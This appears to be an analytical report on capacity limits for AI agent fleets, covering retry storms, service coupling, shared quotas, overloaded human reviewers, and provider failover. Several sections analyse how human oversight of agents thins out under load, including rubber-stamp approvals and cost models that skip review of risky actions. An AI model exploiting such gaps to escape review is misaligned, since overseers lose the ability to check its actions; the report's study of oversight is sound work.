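| Simulated conditions | Agents | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
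|---|---|---|---|
| 50 requests a minute, no added errors | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| the same | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| the same | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| the same | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| 60 a minute, 13% random errors (modelled on the April accident) | 11 | 73% | 18% |
| 20 a minute, 15% random errors | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| 60 a minute, sudden delays | 10 | 100% | 0% |

With HiveMind the agents took longer, because they had to take turns, but nearly all of them finished. The simulated API therefore had enough capacity for the work as long as the requests didn't all arrive together, which is what the coupling view predicts.

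The size of the improvement is less convincing. The agents without HiveMind died from errors that Claude Code would have retried up to ten times, so they were more fragile than most real ones. When Agyemang and colleagues repeated the 11-agent test without HiveMind's retries, 64% of the agents died, and with admission control alone, 82% died. Much of the benefit came from retrying, which agents can do for themselves. The researchers argue that separate retries would collide, but they give no figures for agents that use their own jittered backoff. The tests were also too small for a difference of one or two agents to mean much. The complete HiveMind lost two of the 11 agents in the main experiment and none in the repeat.

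Ten agents also ran against each of two real model servers on local machines. All ten finished on both, with or without HiveMind, because the servers queued excess requests instead of refusing them.

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *CONTINUITYBENCH*, encountered a retry storm while studying failover, the switch to another provider when the first one fails. They held 100 conversations at once and made the main provider fail in all of them. The conversations all switched at the same time to a fallback, the free tier of Google's Gemini, which accepted 15 requests a minute. Clients over that limit received errors, waited exactly two seconds and retried simultaneously. At that rate, 100 clients send 3,000 requests a minute, or 200 times the quota. The fallback stayed unusable, and the test system eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

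Pandey and Singh conclude that exponential backoff with jitter is necessary and sufficient to solve the problem. Their evidence doesn't show that it is sufficient, because the runs that succeeded also used a different fallback, Anthropic's Claude. The original fallback's quota of 15 requests a minute needs nearly seven minutes to admit 100 requests, however the clients space them. The new retry rule allowed at most five tries, with waits totalling about 36 seconds. Jitter would have stopped the retries from synchronising, but most of the conversations would still have failed because the fallback was too small. The synchronised retries made that shortage worse.

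The main experiment varied how much of the conversation the system passed to the fallback model. With the full history, the fallback correctly stated an earlier fact in 744 of 750 failovers. It never did so when it received only the last message, because that message did not contain the fact. If an agent were switched over this way halfway through a task, the service would keep running but the instructions would be lost.

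The same two researchers collected gateway faults in *FAILURE ATLAS* (Pandey and Singh, 2026). Its account of the retry storm is different, with a simulated provider, a momentary error and 25% of requests permanently lost. Both accounts describe the same mechanism, which is more reliable than the figures in either.

A public bug report about the gateway LiteLLM describes a fault that can lock out a customer who has no requests running. The gateway counted each customer's requests in progress, adding one when a request began and subtracting one when it ended. If the provider failed partway through, the gateway skipped the subtraction. After enough failures, the count reached its limit and the gateway rejected all of that customer's requests with a 429 error. An operator who saw the error would naturally ask for a larger quota, but that would only delay the next lockout.

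Another fault appeared in Pandey and Singh's own test program, which kept the histories of its conversations in one shared store. This worked well with five conversations, but with 100 the histories got mixed up and the share of correct answers fell to about 28%, while every request still returned a success code. For an agent that can take actions, this could be more dangerous than a crash, because the agent would continue working from someone else's conversation and a monitor that counts errors would not detect the problem. The atlas contains only five faults, two of them from the researchers' own tests, so it can't show how common any of them is.

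### Agents that never stop trying

Some agents have no limit on retries. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. Their software flagged 74, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. Seventeen of the confirmed loops were retries without a cap. Another was in an assistant that NVIDIA published as a template. As long as the model returns empty replies, the program keeps adding a message that asks for real output and calling the model again.

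When the number of retries, r, has no limit, the safe load that Huang and colleagues define falls to zero. The expected number of attempts per request becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability that an attempt fails. That is 10 attempts when 90% fail and 100 when 99% fail.

Only 0.7% of the scanned projects had confirmed loops. Hou and colleagues read the code without running it, so they can't say whether any loop has ever overloaded a service. The true number is probably higher, since they covered only Python projects built with eight agent frameworks and later found seven loops that their software had missed.

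Retrying a whole task also helps less than it would if each try were independent. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, examines a coding agent that solved 76.1% of benchmark tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three, where independent tries would have solved 98.6%. Yang thinks the failed attempts, which usually stay in the agent's prompt, mislead the model. But the tasks an agent fails once are mostly the hard ones, so it would do worse on the second try even with a clean prompt. A different agent that started afresh each time had an even larger gap, solving 49.5% of tasks in five tries against a predicted 86.7%, and Yang attributes that gap to task difficulty. The data can't separate the two explanations, but under either one, a retry uses capacity and achieves less than the independence formula predicts.

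### Agents and the services they use

According to GitHub (2026), the code-hosting site began working in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided it must design for 30 times its current scale. Vladimir Fedorov, its chief technology officer, wrote that the main reason was rapid growth in agent-driven software development since December.

Fedorov also blames "hidden coupling". A single pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) can involve file storage, permission checks, automated tests, search, notifications and several databases. When one of these slows down, queues build up behind it and retries add to the traffic.

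However, agents did not directly cause the two incidents that led him to write. On 23 April, a software error made GitHub combine some changes wrongly, so new work undid earlier work in 2,092 pull requests. On 27 April, scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, overloaded GitHub's search, and up to 65% of searches failed in some parts of the site for nearly two hours. The traffic came from more than 600,000 internet addresses and was designed to get around GitHub's rate limits, according to GitHub's April availability report (2026).

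An outage of Copilot's coding agent on 9 April is better evidence for the coupling view. When one customer's software reached a rate limit, a bug applied the limit to every user. An update had also tripled or quadrupled the requests to an internal service, which used up the limit faster. Because of a second bug, the stored record that the limit had been reached outlasted the limit itself, so the outage returned several times. About 84% of new agent sessions started late, and some waited 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. Engineers ended the outage by correcting how the limits worked.

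In its report for May, GitHub (2026) says it had more than doubled its effective capacity in four months. It still had nine incidents that month, compared with ten in April. Only the one on 4 May was a plain overload, when database maintenance ran into the busiest part of the week. Several of the others show one system upsetting another:

- On 5 May GitHub tried to add machines and reached an internal limit on copying the files they needed. The software should have slowed down, but the error came with a code it did not recognise. About 8,500 automated code reviews timed out. The repair left behind bad data that caused another failure the next morning.
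- On 7 May engineers were recovering from an earlier incident, and their work slowed some backup databases that no user relied on. A safeguard reacted by slowing other work, including the messages that start Copilot's agents. New coding sessions for pull requests stopped, and review sessions fell by about half.
- On 26 May an automated system that looks for suspicious accounts suspended the account that GitHub uses to run its customers' automated jobs. No new job could start for 96 minutes.

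Without the extra capacity, GitHub might have had many more overloads, because traffic was also growing quickly. But the May incidents show that overload was only a small part of what went wrong after the capacity arrived.

Some of these failures also removed checks on code. For about four and a half hours on 20 April, a data-format error stopped GitHub's default code scanning, which looks for security flaws, from starting on new pull requests. People and agents could still open pull requests during that time. On 7 May, the coding agents stopped along with many of the reviews. Coupling can therefore weaken oversight while the work continues, or stop both, depending on which systems the check and the agent share.

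### Shared quotas, accounts and bills

One customer can also use up a quota that many others share. GitLab offers its customers agents that run on Anthropic's models, and all the customers draw on GitLab's own quota. On 31 March 2026 a single internet address, using automated trial accounts, sent more than 68% of the requests to one part of this service, according to GitLab's *Elevated count of Claude Opus 4.6 rate limit exceeded errors* (2026). Its requests exhausted the quota for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and other customers got frequent errors when they used those models.

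GitLab didn't notice the problem building because it wasn't adding up usage across the two services that shared the quota. It blocked the address and advised customers to switch models in the meantime. It also asked Anthropic for a larger quota, which would have given the abusive accounts more to use unless GitLab limited them separately. Anthropic may have had plenty of idle hardware throughout.

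Billing is another shared dependency. Before a provider runs a model, it checks that the customer's account is in good standing and below its spending cap. If the check wrongly rejects a customer who has paid in full, that customer gets no service, and adding chips does not help. GitHub's mistaken suspension of its own account shows how much damage a fault in account records can do.

Retries can also use up an operator's budget. Pandey and Singh point out that providers charge for text a model wrote before a request failed, so a retry storm can cost money without completing any work. An operator close to its monthly spending cap could use up the remainder this way during a brief outage and lose access for the rest of the month.

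### What spare capacity can absorb

Much of this evidence also fits the view that a shortage of computing is to blame. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its guide to running large services, names server overload as the most common cause of failures that spread. In the database experiment by Huang and colleagues, the same shock that caused a permanent failure at 6,200 requests a second did only brief harm at 4,200. They also describe a real database cluster that was using 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered from a severe surge by itself. In five of the 21 public incidents they surveyed, engineers added capacity to help end the failure.

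But capacity is an expensive way to make retries safe. By the formula for safe load, a service whose clients retry ten times needs capacity for more than 11 times its normal load to be sure of recovering. If the clients retry only twice, it needs capacity for a little over three times its normal load. Lowering the retry limit costs nothing, though more requests will then fail during short interruptions. A provider also can't count on adding servers during a failure. Losing a cache that answers 99% of requests multiplies the load on the systems behind it by 100, and Huang and colleagues doubt that automatic scaling can respond quickly enough.

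Spare hardware does not help when a service refuses work it could have done. Examples include LiteLLM's stuck counter, the rate limit that GitHub applied to everyone, the suspended account and GitLab's exhausted quota. The shortage view explains why an overloaded system is fragile, but it explains little about these cases.

Operators can control how their own agents behave, even though they can't fix the links inside a provider. The fleet of 200 agents would exceed its quota if it restarted all at once after an hour's outage. If the operator restarts 20 agents a minute, their first calls use about 2.4 million uncached tokens a minute. Even with the ordinary use of the agents already running, the fleet stays well below its limit of 10 million, and all 200 agents are running again within ten minutes.

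## The view that human review runs out first

Many software maintainers, security engineers and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) expect human attention to run out before chips or quotas do. They reason that an operator can rent more computing by the hour when a provider has some to spare, whereas finding another reviewer who understands the code and what the agent was supposed to do can take months. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, makes this case for security work. When he led the security team for the programming language Go, he taught new members that outside reports of flaws deserved special treatment. Now that anyone can ask a model to look for flaws, another report is worth little, and the hard part is deciding which findings are real.

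Checking the findings of an AI security scan can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them all would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast Security sells security tools, so it has an interest in this comparison, and a good engineer would dismiss many findings quickly. But even at three minutes each, the checking would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

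### A team that reviews 120 items an hour

The queue formula given earlier for a provider's servers also applies to people. If a team works like a single fast server, reviewing up to μ items an hour while λ arrive, an item spends on average

1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours

waiting and under review. The table uses a team that can review 120 items an hour. Its last column treats the team as ten people who each take five minutes per item, using the formula for several reviewers in *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents.

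| Arrivals an hour | Capacity in use | Average time, one fast server | Average time, ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 3 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 60 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 132 | 110% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

An increase from 114 to 119 arrivals an hour adds about 4% to the work and makes the average time six times as long. At 132 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by 12 an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour day. If arrivals fall to 100 an hour the next morning, the team needs nearly five hours to clear it.

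The fleet of 200 agents described earlier makes 72,000 model calls an hour. This team could review the result of one call in 600.

The simple model leaves out the extra work that AI can create. *Queue & AI* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource and works out when AI can help an overloaded team keep up. Suppose a team of eight receives 10 tasks an hour and has 480 minutes of working time to do them. Each task takes an hour by hand, so the team needs 600 minutes and falls behind. If a person needs 30 minutes to check and repair each task AI does, the team keeps up once AI handles more than 40% of tasks. But if bad results raise that time to 50 minutes, the team falls behind even when AI handles everything.

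Uneven review times also lengthen the queue. One reviewer might spend 10 minutes on every change, while another spends 2 minutes on nine out of ten changes and 82 minutes on the rest. Both average 10 minutes per change. In the standard formula for a single reviewer, the average wait is proportional to the average of the squared review times, so changes wait almost seven times as long for the second reviewer. Agents may well produce this pattern, with many changes that are easy to approve and a few that take all afternoon to understand.

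The model also assumes that items keep arriving however long the queue gets. This is wrong for an agent that stops until someone approves its next action. A fleet of 200 such agents can have at most 200 requests waiting, which the team could clear in 100 minutes. The shortage of reviewers then leaves agents idle. The assumption holds much better for code changes and bug reports, because an agent can submit one and start on the next.

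Finally, the model assumes that reviewers work equally well all day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops this assumption and finds that sending a person more actions to approve can make a system less safe. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are harmful. If a filter sends a reviewer the 50 it rates riskiest, those might include 8 of the harmful ones, and an alert reviewer who catches 90% would stop about 7. If the filter sends all 1,000, a tired reviewer who catches half would stop only 5. The paper's results come from modelling rather than from observing people at work, so the best number to send is unknown.

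### When it is cheaper to skip the review

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model human override as a queue whose manager decides which items to send to it. An AI system gives each item a risk score. The manager can accept the system's decision or pass the item to a person. Each review has a fixed cost, and it also delays everything behind it. The cheapest policy is to ask for a review only if

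expected cost of an AI mistake > cost of the review + cost of the delay it adds.

The last term grows with the backlog. If a review costs $5 and adds $1 in delay costs when the queue is short, an action with an expected loss of $30 goes to a reviewer. If the queue is long and a review would add $40 in delay costs, the same action goes ahead without review. Wang and Rachev prove that the cheapest policy in their model always lets riskier actions go ahead without review as the queue gets longer.

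The policy also sends more items to human reviewers when the AI system becomes less reliable, because each automatic decision then has a higher expected loss. This can fill the queue when reviewers are most needed. Once the arrival rate and the system's unreliability together pass a certain threshold, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing forever.

This bears on whether oversight is the first thing lost, because here a manager reduces it deliberately and is right to do so by the model's standard, the company's own expected financial loss. Harm to outsiders counts only if the company expects to pay for it. The model also ignores reviewers' mistakes, which would probably increase in practice as the queue grew.

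### Code review under heavy AI use

The best-measured case is a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on its developers' tokens, so computing was not the constraint.

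| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People at the company did more reviewing. If the shares and the volumes cover the same periods, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Much of the extra human review was approval without comment. The median reviewer's silent approvals about doubled, while their commented reviews stayed at around three a month.

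He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the idea that thinner review quickly breaks software. It is weaker evidence about security flaws or code that nobody understands, which might take years to cause trouble. The company was also unusually keen on AI and had many new code repositories, where the tools helped most.

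Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has a much larger dataset and reports worse results. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams over about two years. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median wait for a first review rose 157%, and the median time in review rose 442%. Teams also merged 31% more pull requests with no review by a person or an AI tool. Faros gives no starting level for that figure, so unreviewed changes could still be rare.

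These comparisons can't show that AI caused the changes, since anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Faros also reported only statistically significant results, which makes large changes more likely to appear. It reports that incidents per pull request rose 243%, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Monthly incidents rose 58% and merged pull requests per developer rose 16%, which would imply a rise of about 36% in incidents per pull request if the number of developers stayed the same. The figures may come from different groups of teams, but the 243% figure is a poor basis for planning.

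An earlier Faros study, which *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises, found 98% more merged pull requests and 91% longer reviews on teams that used AI heavily. Faros suggests that merges grew by only 16% in the newer data because a review bottleneck held them back. That is possible, but the two studies cover different companies. Both studies mostly describe people using AI tools. In the 2026 data, agents working alone opened fewer than 1% of pull requests.

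Agents' work does not always take longer to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, across many repositories, agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month it covered. They were also less likely to get any review, though that gap was narrowing. At He and colleagues' company, however, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same developer. Reviewers in the first study may have seen easier changes or looked less carefully. Either could shorten merge times, so a fast merge is weak evidence of spare review capacity.

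### Open-source projects that limit submissions

Open-source maintainers have the least control over how much work reaches them, because anyone on the internet can submit a change or a bug report. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and said that some now get hundreds at once. One cause was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that lets people with little knowledge of security search for flaws and send reports automatically.

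*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. People running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the changes they received were low quality or AI-generated. This category is unhelpful because it combines good AI-written changes with bad changes of any origin. Burnout was the greatest worry for people running these projects. One project in ten had banned AI-assisted contributions, and about a third had a formal policy allowing them. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (GitHub, 2026) reports that Ghostty, a terminal program, was moving to contributions by invitation only.

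curl, a program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has written in detail about how its problem changed. At first the reports were mostly nonsense, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that didn't happen. In February 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. From about March the quality rose sharply, but so did the number. By late May curl was getting more than one security report a day, which Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, put at four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working days on them.

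Better reports did not reduce the work. Stenberg says that each one takes hours or days to assess, and that good ones take longer because he can't dismiss them at a glance. In one week in April, he received seven security reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. The others were mostly ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits sent 22 issues after studying the code for a week, apparently with OpenAI's models. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* says that the curl project treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. Curl's reviewers got busier as the models improved, so operators who expect better models to relieve their own reviewers may be disappointed.

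curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, had announced. Paying customers kept their support. The organisations that assign public identifiers to vulnerabilities, of which curl is one, must answer some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg told the programme's officials that curl would not do so and that someone else could handle an emergency.

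None arose. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long time. The maintainers rested and returned to ordinary code. He could not yet say whether attackers had benefited. The flaws that people would have reported in July were still in the software, which devices all over the world kept running. Closing the queue protected the maintainers' attention, but any risk from the delay fell on curl's users.

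### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in important software. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch the flaws. Some open-source maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of the work. The May figures come from an earlier version that the security project Openwall (2026) quoted at the time.

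| Vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and maintainers patched about 3. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four more years to clear the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since patches take time, Anthropic may miss some patches, and some reports won't deserve one. The patched share also doubled, from 6% to 12%.

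Findings also queue before they reach maintainers. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has yet checked. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 valid. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers, and had sent them another 3,225 findings without that review. Some of the roughly 4,100 remaining valid findings were duplicates or bugs that nobody would fix, but Anthropic says many were real and went unreported for lack of capacity.

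Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's data. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the shortage of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. In September, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched findings, while its detailed ledger showed only 202. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If Garrity is right, part of the queue consists of less serious flaws that maintainers could reasonably leave for later.

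Companies fixed their own code much faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic's customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic says open-source fixes take longer because they usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process. The shortage of human attention in open source is therefore partly a shortage of money and paid staff, which weakens the claim that human attention can't be bought.

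### Delay and shallow approval

Overloaded reviewers can take longer or look less carefully. Delay is easy to measure and can be safe if the agent has to wait. Shallow approval is harder to notice because the records still show that a person approved. At He and colleagues' company, a silent approval counted as human review, and the target of merged pull requests gave no information about the change.

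Earlier research on code review gave reasons to expect this. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises studies in which large changes and time pressure made reviewers miss more defects. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines while each reviewer's load doubled.

People also get worse at spotting occasional events the longer they watch for them. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Reviewing an agent's work is more varied, but people who approve a long series of similar commands may also start to miss more problems.

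People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of them. When one in a hundred did, they missed 30%. If the same is true of reviewing agents' actions, people will miss a larger share of the harmful ones as agents become safer and those actions become rarer, even if the total number they miss falls.

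Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement instead of checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them when they needed to respond. When the aid failed to warn them, they responded correctly to about 59% of events, compared with 97% among students who never had an aid. The same bias could affect reviewers at companies where an AI tool comments on most changes before a person sees them. The tool may catch flaws that a tired reviewer would miss, but the reviewer may also assume that nothing is wrong when the tool flags nothing.

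None of these three experiments involved AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents make supervision even harder, because a supervisor has to build a mental picture of the task from a large, mixed stream of information. Developers usually judge agents by speed, accuracy and output, and treat oversight as a separate matter. The argument is convincing, but the paper doesn't measure how much harder supervision becomes. A later section covers experiments with people who approve agents' permission requests.

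### Making review go further

An operator can pause the agents, which curl's maintainers cannot do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds it. If 200 agents send 132 items an hour to the team in the earlier example, pausing 28 agents reduces arrivals to about 114 an hour and the average time to under ten minutes. This seems the most dependable remedy to measure and enforce, but the operator loses some of the output it bought the agents for.

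Sampling, or reviewing a random share of the work, is good at finding repeated mistakes but unlikely to stop a single disaster. A reviewer who checks 5% of actions has a 5% chance of seeing any one harmful action, but a 95% chance of seeing at least one if there are 60. Factories have long inspected their products this way, but no one seems to have published a trial of sampling as the main human check on agents.

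*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends slipping known bad outputs into the queue to measure how many of them reviewers catch. Airports similarly add pictures of weapons to X-ray images. This also makes bad items less rare, which should help with the problem that Wolfe and colleagues found. But it takes up review time, so a team near its limit would have to reduce its other work first.

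Ranking by risk is more promising, and Project Glasswing has tried it on a large scale. In May, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings, about a quarter, critical or high. People had checked 1,752 of those and agreed with the severity rating for 62%. That makes the ranking useful but far from reliable, and the figure doesn't measure how many serious flaws the model rated too low. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft filtered findings before maintainers saw them, reducing thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This saved the maintainers a great deal of work, though GitHub and Microsoft had to do the filtering.

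A person can also review an agent's plan once instead of approving every step. If a task involves 100 tool calls, this replaces up to 100 decisions with a single longer one. But the agent may depart from the plan or run into something nobody considered when approving it. No published trial seems to compare how many harmful actions each kind of review stops.

Hiring more reviewers works if they are good enough and the work doesn't grow faster than the team. To handle 132 items an hour in an average of three minutes each, the example team would need capacity for 152 an hour, 27% more than it has. Hiring for one stage can also move the queue to the next stage. Anthropic paid six firms to confirm vulnerabilities, and thousands of confirmed findings then waited for someone to report or patch them.

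Stenberg says curl could pay more developers if more companies bought support contracts. The July pause gave companies a reason to buy one, since paying customers kept their support while everyone else had to wait, but no new customers signed up.

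## Whether using several providers protects a deployment

An operator can set its agents to switch to a second provider when the first one fails. People who blame outages on a shortage of computing have good reason to favor this, because a second provider adds a second set of chips, though it helps only if some of them are free. People who blame tight coupling expect less from it, because one fault can stop two rival companies if they rent servers in the same building, depend on the same cloud, or receive each other's customers in an emergency.

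### The arithmetic of a shared cause

A service that is down 1% of the time is down for 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. If two such services fail independently, meaning that a failure of one doesn't change the odds of the other failing, both are down at once 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or about 4.3 minutes a month.

Now suppose that a share s of each service's downtime comes from a cause that takes out both. They are then down together for about

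s × 0.01 + ((1 − s) × 0.01)²

of the time. The shared cause contributes s × 0.01, and separate failures that happen to coincide contribute the rest.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both services down, per 30-day month |
|---|---|
| none | 4.3 minutes |
| 1% | 8.6 minutes |
| 5% | 25 minutes |
| 10% | 47 minutes |
| 25% | 1.8 hours |

If 10% of each service's downtime has a shared cause, a second provider is still well worth having, because it cuts the operator's downtime from 7.2 hours a month to 47 minutes. Those 47 minutes are eleven times what we would expect if the two services failed independently. A third provider with the same exposure would only reduce the downtime to 43 minutes, whereas three independent services would all be down together for less than 3 seconds a month.

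Customers who leave a failed provider can also overload the one they switch to. Suppose two providers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and one fails. The other has room for about 43% of the failed provider's work (30 ÷ 70) and overloads if more arrives. Failover therefore protects an operator best when few other operators switch at the same time.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half of each other. Claude Code, Anthropic's API and OpenAI's Codex also had errors, so the failures affected agents as well as chat users. The table gives the events in UTC, seven hours ahead of California. The times come from WIRED, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and two pages from Pulsetic, a monitoring company that copies providers' status notices: *Elevated errors for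 multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, reports that Grok is failing on the web, on phones and through its API |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 13:50 | Anthropic lists seven affected models, all from its Mythos, Fable and Opus lines |
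| 14:43 | Some users lose ChatGPT and Codex |
| 14:58 | OpenAI opens an incident on its status page |
| 15:17 | OpenAI has a fix in place, according to its spokesperson |
| 15:25 | Anthropic says only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have errors |
| 15:50 | OpenAI's status page reports a mitigation |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 17:05 | SpaceXAI says Grok has recovered |

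Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' notices and found that all three services had trouble at once for 93 minutes, from 14:43 until Claude recovered. If OpenAI's problem ended at 15:17, as its spokesperson told WIRED, the overlap lasted only 34 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a second period of errors at OpenAI later that morning, which may explain the difference.

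Claude had errors for 173 minutes. An operator that switched from Claude to ChatGPT would have had a working backup for 139 of those minutes (80%) by the spokesperson's account, or 80 (46%) by Ticong's. If the failures had been independent and ChatGPT were down 1% of the time, the expected share would have been 99%. Switching to Grok would have gained the operator seven minutes. These were partial outages, so some requests got through even at the worst times.

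Other backups would have done better. Some users reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident that day. Claude Sonnet 5 wasn't on Anthropic's list of affected models and seems to have had only brief trouble shortly after 16:00. For many operators, the best backup that morning may have been a smaller model from the same provider.

The companies gave three different explanations. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Elon Musk promised corrective action, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose the cause. Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue and declined to comment further to WIRED. OpenAI cited a routing error, which means its systems sent requests to the wrong place.

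No company has confirmed a common cause for the outages. A failure at a shared cloud or network company would normally be the first explanation to consider, but Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, said its services were working normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

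### What could have linked the three failures

A fault at a shared site in Memphis is the most likely explanation for Claude and Grok failing seven minutes apart. Anthropic leases Colossus 1 there, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the newer site nearby. Claude's users saw overload errors (code 529), according to an automated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A company that had just lost many of its servers would probably return such errors.

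Claude fails often enough that its failing at about the same time as Grok could be a coincidence. *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (Tomas, 2026) counted 55 incidents at Anthropic that month and none at xAI. At about two Anthropic incidents a day, the chance that one starts within seven minutes before or after a Grok failure is roughly 2%. Counting only major incidents like this one makes the chance smaller.

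The shared site is an inference, because SpaceXAI didn't name the partners it apologised to. They could have included Cursor or Google, which pays SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity, according to TechYes' *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* (2026), a repost of another outlet's story. Anthropic also runs models on hardware from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it could have had a fault of its own. Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok, which is consistent with either Anthropic moving work to other sites or the two failures being unrelated.

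A fault in Memphis doesn't explain ChatGPT's outage, because nothing suggests that OpenAI runs its service there. Users switching from Claude and Grok could have overloaded ChatGPT, as some people on X proposed, but the evidence for this is weak. ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, and people usually try another chatbot much sooner than that when theirs stops working. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users also saw 404 ("not found") errors, and these fit a routing fault better than an overload.

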